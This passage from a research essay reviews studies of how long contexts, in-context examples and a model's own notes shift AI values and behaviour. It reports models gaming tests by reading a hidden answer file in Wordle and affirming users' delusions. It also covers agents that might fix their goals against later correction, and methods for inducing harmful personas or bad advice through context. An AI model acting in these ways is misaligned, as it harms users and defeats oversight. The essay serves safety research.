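The result depends heavily on the exponent. For a prior of −20, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the number of examples needed from 400 to 72, or about 36,000 tokens. Raising it to 0.7 increases the number to about 21,700, or nearly 11 million tokens, ten times the context windows of late 2026. An exponent above 1 would change the conclusion, because the total evidence from an endless series of examples would have a ceiling, and the examples could never overcome a strong enough prior. Premise 1 therefore holds without limit only if a stays below 1 over far longer series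 of examples than anyone used to fit it. The premise also requires g to stay above zero, and training seems to have brought g close to zero for insults, where Ackerman and Panickssery found a flat curve.

The models behind these curves date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small by current standards. Training can change both the prior and the weight of each example, so neither number can be assumed to hold for a model like Claude Fable 5.2. Arora and colleagues also found that many of their models degraded near the end of the context window, so they discarded the last tenth of each context. In very long contexts, ordinary errors could therefore be mistaken for a change in disposition.

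### Mixed evidence

In all of these experiments, every example in the context favoured the same behaviour. Real contexts are usually mixed. For example, an agent that cuts one corner in a day's work may also have written forty honest test reports.

The model of Bigelow and colleagues extends naturally to such cases, although they didn't test this. In their derivation, the evidence depends on the number of examples that fit the new behaviour minus the number that fit the old one. If a share f of the examples favours the new behaviour, the evidence shrinks from g·N^(1−a) to g·(2f − 1)·N^(1−a). If 60% favour the new behaviour and 40% the old, only a fifth of the evidence remains. Under the illustrative values above, a prior of −10 would then take 2,500 examples to overcome instead of 100. An even split would never overcome the prior, and a context in which most examples fit the trained behaviour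 would strengthen that behaviour as the context grew.

This is a serious problem for the argument in ordinary runs. At the start of a run, a model's behaviour comes mostly from its training, and each early step stays in the context as an example of the trained disposition. Contrary evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a persistent user, a biased stream of documents or a record that another model wrote. It also has to keep coming until it outnumbers the examples that the model keeps adding.

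### Adding up examples or finding the right one

The calculations so far also assume that a model combines all the examples in its context into one running total. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found signs that something simpler accounts for much of the benefit of long contexts. They gave open models up to about 2,000 labelled examples of tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. For a version of Llama 2 with a long context window, going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points.

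A model could gain this way because it learns the categories better from seeing many examples together, or because a larger collection is more likely to contain a question much like the new one. To separate these explanations, Bertsch and colleagues had the model process the examples in small blocks that were mostly cut off from one another, while still letting it use all of them to answer the new question. On the banking task, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of normal performance. The model mainly needed to be able to find the examples when it answered, and the examples didn't need to inform one another over long distances.

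Other results fit this explanation. With only one example, choosing the one most similar to the new question instead of a random one improved accuracy on the banking task by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, the advantage fell to 4.9 points, presumably because a random set that large already contains good matches. On a simple task with 151 categories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B stopped improving fairly early as the number of examples grew.

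If models use long contexts mainly to find similar cases and copy them, a long context threatens a trained disposition mainly in situations like those it already contains. A model asked for help with a nerve agent after half a million tokens of debugging would have nothing similar to copy. An agent that had already bent a reporting rule thirty times would have a close match the next time it wrote a report. Under the accumulation model, the effect of either history would instead depend on how much evidence it contained for a general change in behaviour, rather than mainly on its similarity to the new situation.

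The shape of the curves can't show which process is responsible, because finding matches also brings diminishing returns. If examples arrive in random order, the chance that the nth is the best match so far is 1/n. Finding matches doesn't explain all the results, however. In the persona experiments, each new question concerned a different statement, and the models still picked up the general pattern. Bertsch and colleagues also studied classification, where a close match usually supplies the right label, and a conflict with a trained refusal might work differently.

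### A tipping point inside the model

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, used the way a model processes text to derive the point at which its behavior switches. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gave an exact formula for a single attention head, the component that sets how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) extended it to whole models. According to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*, a study by the two appeared in the journal *Patterns* that October.

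A model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The dot product of two vectors is larger when they are long and point in similar directions. Let B be the vector for a typical good answer, D the vector for a typical bad one, and P₁, P₂ and so on the vectors for the pieces of the conversation so far. Attention takes a weighted average of the conversation vectors, and the next sentence is good or bad depending on whether that average has a larger dot product with B or with D.

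If the conversation starts out closer to B, the model gives a good answer, which then becomes part of the conversation. One might expect this to make the next good answer more likely. But if B·D is larger than B·B, which can happen when D is the longer vector, each good answer moves the average slightly in favour of D. The number of good answers before the switch is then

n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D)·exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B)·exp(B·B/T)]

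rounded up to a whole number, where T is a scaling constant. The top line measures how far the conversation so far favours good answers, and the bottom line measures how much of that lead each new good answer uses up.

The paper illustrates the effect of the context in two dimensions, with B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The conversation has two neutral pieces at (0.4, −0.3) and two pieces of added content. With T = 1, the model switches after one good answer if the added content is at (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, and after four if it is at (−0.2, −0.2). The conversation is the same length in both cases.

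Both this formula and the belief-dynamics model compare an initial lead with the push from each new piece of text, but they differ on what training can achieve. In the belief-dynamics model, enough one-sided examples overcome any finite prior if a is below 1. In the tipping-point formula, good answers reinforce themselves whenever B·B is larger than B·D, and a run of them never tips over into bad ones. Johnson and Huo note that training could in principle create this condition by moving B and D far enough apart, but that a new subject or a hostile prompt could undo it.

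There is still little evidence for the formula on the question that matters here. When six models with between 124 million and 410 million weights answered prompts such as "Is the Earth flat?", the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases. A rule that always predicted an immediate switch was right in 13, so the formula's advantage rests on three cases. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, extended the tests to a model with 12 billion weights and correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. GPT-2, one of the models in both studies, had no safety training for the context to compete with.

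The derivation in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) also reduces each layer of a model to one effective attention head and ignores positional encoding, the information about where each token is in the text. Ignoring position is a large omission for long contexts, because the formula then can't show whether a system prompt half a million tokens back still has as much influence as it did at the start.

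Johnson and Huo's 12-billion-weight study also examined real conversations for features that predicted whether the chatbot's next reply would be undesirable. The data were 207,443 replies from 3,278 conversations, which Stanford researchers had collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. An undesirable reply was more likely when a larger share of the conversation so far was undesirable (odds ratio 4.7, where 1 means no association) and when the user's latest message was undesirable (odds ratio 2.7). Conversation length by itself had an odds ratio of 1.04, statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

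That fits the calculation for mixed evidence, where the balance of the context determines which way added length shifts the model. It also resembles what Ding and colleagues found in coding sessions, where the shift in manner came early and didn't grow. But the sample is small and unusual, and the size of an odds ratio depends on the scale of the underlying quantity, so 4.7 and 2.7 aren't directly comparable. The analysis also can't separate the earlier text's influence from the user's. A user who keeps steering towards the same delusion would produce a one-sided conversation and an undesirable next reply, even if the earlier replies had no effect on the model.

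## Whether examples in the context shift broad values or only the task at hand

The experiments behind these curves mostly tested models on the same behaviour shown in their examples. A model that insults the user after reading a hundred insults may have picked up only a habit. Premise 2 is that the context shifts values, which would require examples of one behaviour to also change the model's choices about matters the examples never mention.

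Training on a narrow task can shift a model's broad values. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. Nature Asia (2026), summarising a later version of the study, reports that about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were misaligned, against 0% for the original model. The effect disappeared when the examples included an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security. This suggests that the change came more from what the code implied about its writer than from the code itself.

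Betley and colleagues also put up to 256 such examples in GPT-4o's context and couldn't reproduce the effect. That looked like good evidence against premise 2.

### Bad advice that spreads

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, got a different result with different examples. They used three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, personal finance and extreme sports. In each example, someone asks an innocent question and gets a harmful answer, such as telling a parent to put a child's education fund into cryptocurrencies instead of a savings account. The researchers placed 16 examples from one dataset in the prompt, then asked open-ended questions from a set of 48, leaving out any on the dataset's subject. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment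 and was reasonably coherent.

A second kind of example contained popular errors from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but no harmful advice. One example claimed that knowing a person's true name lets you curse them. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after 16 examples of each kind.

| Model | After bad advice | After popular errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
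| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

Without examples, the same models gave no misaligned answers, apart from one doubtful Gemini 3 Pro reply about keeping a neighbour off a lawn. Two of the researchers checked 136 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 91% and 93% of them. Where they disagreed, GPT-4o's verdicts were usually too lenient. The effect is therefore real, but its size varies widely between models. Larger models weren't safer. In nine comparisons within a model family, the larger model had a clearly higher rate of misaligned answers in five and a clearly lower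 rate in one. Letting a model reason before answering didn't help either.

Afonin and colleagues varied the number of popular misconceptions in the context from 2 to 32 for two of the models, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking. Both models gave misaligned answers more often as the number increased. The rise was steeper for Gemini, which gave some misaligned answers after only two examples. With one misconception about bulls and the colour red in its context and another about how much of the brain people use, it advised someone who needed money to gamble their savings at a casino. In a separate test of four models with 64 pieces of bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the dataset. These contexts are all much shorter than an agent run's, so the effect doesn't require a long context. It is unknown whether the effect keeps growing over hundreds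 of thousands of tokens.

The effect depends on the examples agreeing. When a quarter of them were truthful, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 24.2% to 7.9%, and when half were truthful it fell to 1.6%, roughly as the accumulation formula predicts. An agent whose context shows mostly good behavior is much less exposed than these headline rates suggest.

The original failure with insecure code apparently happened because code examples make a model write more code, which leaves little room for bad advice. Afonin and colleagues also tried 64 examples of insecure code, and none of the four models gave a misaligned answer. Qwen3 Max responded to a request for hangover help by writing part of a web server. Format matters in fine-tuning as well. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) converted training examples between advice and code while keeping their content, and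 found that the code versions produced much less misalignment.

### What the models wrote before answering

Afonin and colleagues examined 264 misaligned answers from models that write out their reasoning first. In about two thirds, the reasoning contained "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". One question came from an untrained swimmer who planned to try a friend's scuba equipment in the ocean the next day. Gemini 3 Pro identified the danger in its reasoning but concluded that "providing safety warnings would break the pattern", and it answered that nothing bad would happen. On another attempt at the same question, the model put safety first and listed burst lungs and drowning among the risks.

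The reasoning treats the harm as a drawback and accepts it for the sake of consistency, which would be odd if the model had come to value recklessness or to care less about divers. Written reasoning can misreport what drives an answer, so Afonin and colleagues also tested whether safety and continuing the pattern were competing aims. If they were, telling the model which to prefer should change the rate. Adding "Prioritize Safety" to the start of the prompt cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 24.2% to 1.2%, and an instruction to prioritise the context raised it to 41.2%. Kimi K2 Thinking's rate moved the same way. Grok 4's fell only to 4.1% with the safety instruction and hardly changed with the other.

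Two words removed nearly all of the effect in the most susceptible model. Judged by how easily it was corrected, the change was very shallow, even though it extended well beyond the subject of the examples.

### Harmless facts about harmful people

The examples don't have to show bad behaviour or even errors. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, filled a context with questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music. Each fact was true and harmless, and none identified him by itself. The researchers then asked Llama 3.3 70B for its name and its parents' names. In separate conversations with the same facts, they asked what it would do if it ruled the world and what it thought about men and women.

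After about six facts, the model answered half of the identity questions as Hitler. Its average alignment score on five open-ended questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. The score fell less, from about 91 to 74, on a broader set of 38 questions that included many on daily life and science. The method also worked with the killer robot from the *Terminator* films and, less completely, with American presidents.

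Even 90 examples in the context produced essentially no change of persona with three other datasets, which came from earlier work on fine-tuning and covered German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. Yet *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on archaic bird names can make a model answer like someone living in the 1800s. Berczi and colleagues think that examples in context work only when they point to a character the model already knows well from training, and a list of dishes doesn't point to anyone in particular.

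A follow-up by Kim, Berczi and Ududec covered nine personas and thirteen models. Between 3 and 10 biographical facts were enough for a model to answer as the figure half the time. Harmless figures produced almost no misalignment even when the model adopted them fully, whereas models that adopted harmful figures expressed those figures' views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. The change depended on who the facts described. If biographical facts simply weakened safety training, harmless figures should have caused some misalignment too.

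Berczi and colleagues also tested whether context could restore alignment that training had removed. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 into the Hitler persona, then added ordinary assistant answers to its context. The added text recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, and 14% when it had been trained for five. More training made the persona harder to reverse through context, at least with the amount of text they used.

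### Structure that the model can't carry over

A different kind of experiment suggests a limit on what contexts can do. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid that the models never saw. They then gave the models a long sequence of words produced by stepping at random between neighbouring squares. In the open models they tested, the activations for the words gradually came to match the layout of the grid, so the models had learned a structure that was not in their training.

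The researchers then tested whether the models could use the learned structure. They added examples of a simple rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked for a new case. The open models did badly, reaching only about 40% accuracy even on some of the easier grids. Accuracy rose substantially when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call the learned structure largely "inert" because it was present in the activations but did little to help with the new task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason in writing, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

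The word-grid result fits the failure with cities and dishes, though word grids aren't values and the models tested are now more than a year old. A few facts can make a model draw on an outlook it already learned in training, including opinions on many subjects. Building a new outlook from the context and applying it elsewhere looks much harder. For premise 2, this makes a shift to a familiar character more plausible than the gradual formation of a new value. That is only slightly reassuring in the hospital fundraiser case, because a fundraiser who cares only about money is a familiar character.

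### A changed value or a character being played

On the inferred-character reading, a model treats its context as evidence about who is writing the answers and continues as that writer. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* describes models acting on personas consistent with the behaviour in their context. Given sixteen examples of reckless financial advice, the model would infer a reckless adviser, who would presumably give reckless advice about diving too. The alternative is that the examples changed the model's own values.

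Several findings favour the explanation that the model infers a character from the examples. Afonin and colleagues found that conspiracy theories in the context made Gemini 3 Pro give misaligned answers 32.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for logical falsehoods such as the claim that not all positive numbers are positive. Both are false, but only a conspiracy theory suggests much about the person asserting it. Berczi and colleagues mixed ordinary assistant answers with facts about Hitler that carried a formatting tag. The model adopted the Hitler persona when a question had the tag and answered more like the assistant when it didn't, so a single context could support both characters. Fine-tuning can produce the same split, however, so this result doesn't settle the matter.

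Measurements inside the model support the same conclusion. Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. They applied it to claims that a historical figure believed but that are now known to be false, such as the belief of Darwin's contemporaries that an invisible ether carries light. Biographical facts in the context led models to speak as the figure but barely changed how they represented such claims. By contrast, fine-tuning on bad medical advice moved the probe's scores for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities 28% of the way from its average for falsehoods to its average for truths. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

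The comparison isn't quite even, since 32 facts made the model adopt the figure's identity only about half the time. It also concerns factual beliefs. Nobody in that study probed a model with narrow bad advice in its context, a test that would be more relevant to Afonin and colleagues' results.

Li and colleagues found another difference between fine-tuning and examples in the context. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models behaved worst on prompts that they represented as similar to the training data. Eight examples in the context produced no such pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that an evil persona poorly explains the effects of fine-tuning, and *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) also questions how consistent that persona is. Neither objection counts against the character reading for examples in context.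 But the eight examples were openly evil answers to varied questions, so their broad effect is unsurprising.

It would be most useful to observe how a model behaves once it stops taking the examples as a guide to who it is. The instruction "Prioritize Safety" doesn't test this cleanly, because it tells the model which answers the operator wants, and a model with changed values might still obey. A tester could instead keep the examples, add only that they come from a collection of other people's bad advice, and then present decisions in a different format, so the model has no pattern to complete. The harmful choices should mostly disappear if the model had been playing a character, but if its values had changed, they should continue in the direction the new value predicts.

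*Personascope*, a later project by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, comes close by asking models to step out of any character they have been playing and checking whether their conduct matches the persona. With 32 examples in its context, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as the Harry Potter villain Lord Voldemort, then refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. A fine-tuned version suggested finding something compromising in the journalists' past. Discussing their earlier experiments, Berczi and colleagues accepted that personas induced in context are "largely role-play". Their initial findings also include cases where the model seems unaware that it is imitating anyone. Those cases matter most for premise 2, because a model can't easily stop playing a role if it doesn't recognise that it is playing one.

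All of these experiments leave the examples in context. Berczi and colleagues opened a new conversation for each question, but put the same facts at the top every time. To test durability, researchers could have the model do some work with the examples in context, such as writing a savings plan for a family, then delete the examples but keep the plan. If the model's later advice to the family stayed reckless, its own writing would be sustaining the shift.

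## Whether a model's own conclusions add weight

Premise 3, that a model's own conclusions count as further evidence, holds only if language models fall short of ideal reasoning. If an agent reads an email, concludes from it that a hospital needs money, and writes this down, its only evidence is still the email, however often it rereads the note. But a model trained to continue text responds to patterns, and a conclusion repeated a hundred times is a very strong pattern, so the repetition could add weight.

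However, a real reasoner, unlike an ideal one, has not already drawn every consequence of what it knows. A student who knows the axioms of geometry still learns something by working through a proof. Likewise, a model that reasons for a thousand steps may find that two of its commitments conflict, and it can reasonably change its mind in response. But it can make that discovery only once, so if it grows more confident each time it rereads its reasoning, it is counting the same evidence again.

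### Counting the same evidence twice

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) traces this error to the difference between predicting someone else's action and choosing one's own. In the paper's example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. A model is trained on records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose for itself without that knowledge, so it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random. If it interprets its own choice the way it would interpret the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked.

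Let w be the location of the prize, a the model's choice, and o what it finds in the box. The two ways of updating are

mistaken: P(w | a, o) ∝ P(w)·P(a | w)·P(o | w, a)

correct: P(w | do(a), o) ∝ P(w)·P(o | w, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself. The correct version leaves out P(a | w) because the model's choice didn't depend on where the prize was. The model can learn from what it finds in the box, but not from the fact that it opened it. In an agent run, the result of a software test is evidence about the software, and the agent's earlier remark that the test would probably pass is not.

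Suppose the email leaves the agent 75% confident that the hospital needs money, which is odds of 3 to 1. The agent writes a note with that conclusion. If it later mistakes the note for an independent report as reliable as the email, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. A second note treated the same way raises them to 27 to 1. After five notes they are 729 to 1, or 99.9%, even though the only evidence is still the email, which justified 75%.

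This assumes that the agent always writes down the conclusion it finds more likely. A language model usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so it would sometimes write the opposite. With the same numbers, there is a 62.5% chance that the agent writes in its first note that the hospital needs money, which raises its confidence to 90%, and a 37.5% chance that it writes the opposite, which lowers its confidence to 50%. The average is still 75%. Almost every run that continues like this ends in near certainty, with three quarters of the runs concluding that the hospital needs money and one quarter concluding that it doesn't.

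This is a serious limit for premise 3. If training has made a behaviour a million times less likely than its alternative, double counting would lock in that behaviour in only about one run in a million. In nearly all the others, it would strengthen the trained disposition. A model will move against its training only if something else first pushes it that way, or if its updates are systematically biased in one direction. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a way to detect one kind of bias. It fits a line that predicts how much a model's belief changes during reasoning from its starting belief. For an ideal reasoner the slope is zero, because the starting belief alone would not predict the change. A positive slope means that the model tends to move further towards whatever it already believed.

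Training can also make a model less prone to treat its own guesses as knowledge. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), a model played a game that involved opening a padlock with a 15-bit code. Ten bits never changed and five were random, so the model could only guess those five. Further training on its own simulated attempts reduced the error. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, which might have a similar effect.

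### A record of mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named words each turn and asked for a running total of their numbers. They edited the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

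With an error-free record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone was not the problem. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Greater size had helped the models cope with length, but it didn't protect them from their own apparent mistakes. Ortega and colleagues described this confusion. A page of wrong sums is good evidence that its writer is bad at sums, so anyone predicting that writer should expect another wrong one, but a model that is trying to find the right total has no reason to add badly because of it.

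By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models from Alibaba that reason before answering stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another possible cause is that the software removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, so they could work on each new turn independently. When the researchers asked ordinary models to reason step by step and kept that reasoning in the context, accuracy still fell as the error rate in the record rose. An agent whose harness keeps its old reasoning might therefore be less protected from its earlier errors than the Qwen3 result suggests.

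A model can also ignore a bad precedent more easily in arithmetic, because it can redo the sum. It has no such check when the question is what matters more, except perhaps its trained disposition. Reasoning before answering did not protect models from the bad advice that Afonin and colleagues put in their contexts, which suggests that the Qwen3 result may not extend to values.

### Corrections that fade

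*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) examines a case closer to values. Simulated users described delusions to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. The models tended to affirm the delusions. Luthra then intervened partway through, for example by telling the model to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, or having it assess its own conduct. Each intervention produced explicit pushback, but the models were affirming the delusions again within a few turns of the user resuming the story.

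The models knew enough to criticise the claims, because they did so correctly when Luthra presented the same claims in isolation. Luthra's preferred explanation is that the models condition on their own earlier validating replies, which a brief correction can't outweigh. Luthra hasn't tested this explanation. The study also used small samples, and Luthra ran most of the interventions only on Haiku.

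The user's messages could also explain the relapse, since they kept pressing in the same direction. But repetition doesn't always have much effect. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that seven models affirmed a repeated false statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Some of those statements were as plainly false as a square having five sides, though, and a delusion built up over an hour may be harder to resist. A better test would keep every message from the user and replace the model's affirming replies with neutral ones. If the correction then lasted, the model's own words would have caused the relapse.

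Mehta, Moore and colleagues (*The Dynamics of Delusion*, 2026) tried to separate these influences statistically in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. In their model, each delusional message raises the log-odds that later messages will be delusional, and the effect fades exponentially. A user's message had a strong effect on the chatbot that halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's own messages had a weaker immediate effect on its later ones, but this effect took about 2.5 turns to halve. Because these effects overlapped and added up, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, at 1.09 log-odds, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional reply.

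This is some of the best evidence for premise 3 from real conversations, but the effect appears limited. After ten more replies, only about 6% of a message's influence remains. For the average user in the study, even an endless series of delusional replies would add little more than 5 to the log-odds, nearly all of it within the first dozen messages. That wouldn't overcome a prior of −10, the weakest in the earlier table of illustrative dispositions. However, Mehta and colleagues built exponential decay into their model, so it would miss a faint influence that lasted for hundreds of messages. Their data were also only observational. If a conversation stayed on a mystical subject for a while, the subject could produce one delusional reply after another, and this might be mistaken for the chatbot's influence on itself.

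A model's earlier replies can also make it more cautious. 404 Media describes a study in which the chatbots that scored higher on safety became more careful as conversations with a delusional user went on. This would happen if those chatbots started out cautious and then treated their own earlier conclusions as new evidence, but they may instead have noticed more signs of trouble.

### Cheating over ten games

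Agents that act have a further reason to repeat themselves, because they learn what works. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in a row with the whole history in context. The researchers hid a file containing the answer among other files the model could open, and reading it counted as cheating. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 of these ten-game series.

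The models often played several games before they first cheated. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again, and Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive". Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this setting.

The word "addictive" suggests that cheating changed what the model was willing to do, but two simpler explanations are possible. After its first success, the model knows where the answer is, so a model that had been willing to cheat all along would start at that point and continue. Also, series that contain one act of cheating disproportionately involve a model that was inclined to cheat from the start, so a high rate of repetition is unsurprising even if the first act had no effect on the second. To isolate the effect of precedent, a tester could show one group of models the file's location in an error message and give another group a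 record in which they had already opened the file. Both groups would know where to look, but only the second would have cheating in its history.

In single games, explicitly forbidding cheating made it less common but didn't eliminate it. Models playing *Wordle* in the main benchmark had no rule against reading other files, so some of what the researchers counted as cheating may have seemed permitted. But Roth and colleagues found examples in the models' reasoning where a model acknowledged the rules before it broke them.

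### Conclusions that change what a goal means

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), the AI alignment writer Seth Herd argues that what an AI system learns can change its goals in practice even if nothing alters the goals directly. He compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after finding out that meat comes from killing animals, or one who learns that hiding information helps them get what they want. An AI agent might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems and store that conclusion. Its trained aim of being helpful and harmless to people would then apply to many more beings, although the wording of the aim would be the same.

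Values can change this way without double counting, because the agent only has to draw a consequence it hadn't drawn before and act on it consistently. The change is also hard to classify as either a new belief or a new value. A tester can tell a model to assume that a drug doesn't work, but who counts as a person is partly a question about what matters. If the agent began to protect other AI systems at its users' expense, users would have good reason to call that a change in values.

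Herd's argument is mostly about memory that lasts beyond one session, such as stored notes or further training. One commenter on the post called learning within the context "way too weak to matter", but was discussing whether models can pick up new skills after release. A model needs no new skill to apply a single sentence about who counts as a person.

Herd also expects reflection to make values more stable, and calls this process "value crystallization". A later post, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, describes the steps. An agent working on a long task often has to ask why it is pursuing a subgoal, and the answer is some larger goal. If it keeps asking, it reaches goals that training left vague. To make them precise, it may imagine situations far from its training, such as being in charge of its own affairs, where its trained dispositions may lead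 to unexpected conclusions. It may then notice that its goals compete for the same resources, rank them, and try to prevent its future self from changing the ranking.

The result could be good or bad, depending on which goals the agent fixes in place. Herd doesn't claim to know which is more likely and found no experiments that directly tested the idea as of September 2025. In one informal session, Claude Opus 4.1 came up with the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting its goals. This shows that current models can come up with the idea, but not that they would act on it. A ranking written into a context would also work only if the model followed it in later steps. Under the accumulation account in the third section, the ranking would be one more piece of text with limited weight.

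An experiment on repetitive work gives a rough idea of how far experience can move a model's stated opinions. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026) reports on 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in which each agent was "Worker C" on a team that summarised technical documents. The manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents and made the other half revise adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The experiment also varied pay, how polite the manager was and whether poor performers faced replacement. Afterwards, every agent completed a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

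The repetitive work made the agents more doubtful about the system's legitimacy, and the effect was largest for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. In Sonnet, this was about 0.6 standard deviations, which sounds much larger because its answers varied little between sessions. Pay and manners made no big difference.

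In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future instances, and new agents read these notes before doing the easy version of the work. Those given notes from the harsh condition showed some of the same shift, even though the notes seldom mentioned politics. The notes were testimony about working conditions the new agents hadn't seen, so even an ideal reasoner might respond to them. The main experiment can't isolate the effect of the agents' own conclusions either, because the manager's rejections stayed in the context alongside what the agents wrote. The survey also measured opinions rather than choices, and some agents showed signs of knowing they were in a study. According to the write-up, the agents were in a sense playing a role.

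### Where copies of one model end up

When two copies of a model talk to each other, nearly everything in the context is the model's own writing. Anthropic described such dialogues in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report that accompanies a model's release. By 30 turns, most of them had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages, according to the passage that IFLScience quotes. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, an attractor being a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. It had not trained the model to do this on purpose. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, as quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*

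Double counting alone wouldn't make separate runs converge. In the hospital example, small random differences at the start led some runs to one conclusion and some to the other. The Opus 4 dialogues mostly moved toward the same topic, so something else must have influenced them. Since the opening instruction left the subject open, the most likely source is the model's weights. However, a conversation's topic isn't a belief, and conversations can move predictably, as from greetings to farewells, without any error in reasoning.

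Results from later models support the idea that training determines which topics these conversations turn to. Anthropic repeated the exercise for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on that card, describes 200 dialogues of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of dialogues) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Haiku 4.5 most often talked about the conversation itself (about 50%), and Opus 4.6 about whether what it was saying was a performance (about 46%). The set-up was the same for all seven, so these differences come from the models.

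If the same holds for values, a model could end a long run with values far from those it started with and still be following its training. The change would look like drift to anyone who knew only how the model behaves in a fresh context, but a developer could find it before release by running the model for long enough. Thirty turns is much shorter than a run of three thousand steps, and counting topics doesn't show whether either copy would have decided anything else differently.

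## How stated values and persona move in long conversations

Premise 4 requires real use to supply enough evidence, mostly in one direction. In a conversation, that depends on what people say to the model and on whether the effects of successive messages add up. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted a simple equation that helps to tell the possibilities apart. If D(t) is the model's distance at turn t from the behaviour it should show, then

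D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

where a is the push from each turn and b is the effect of the existing distance on the next change.

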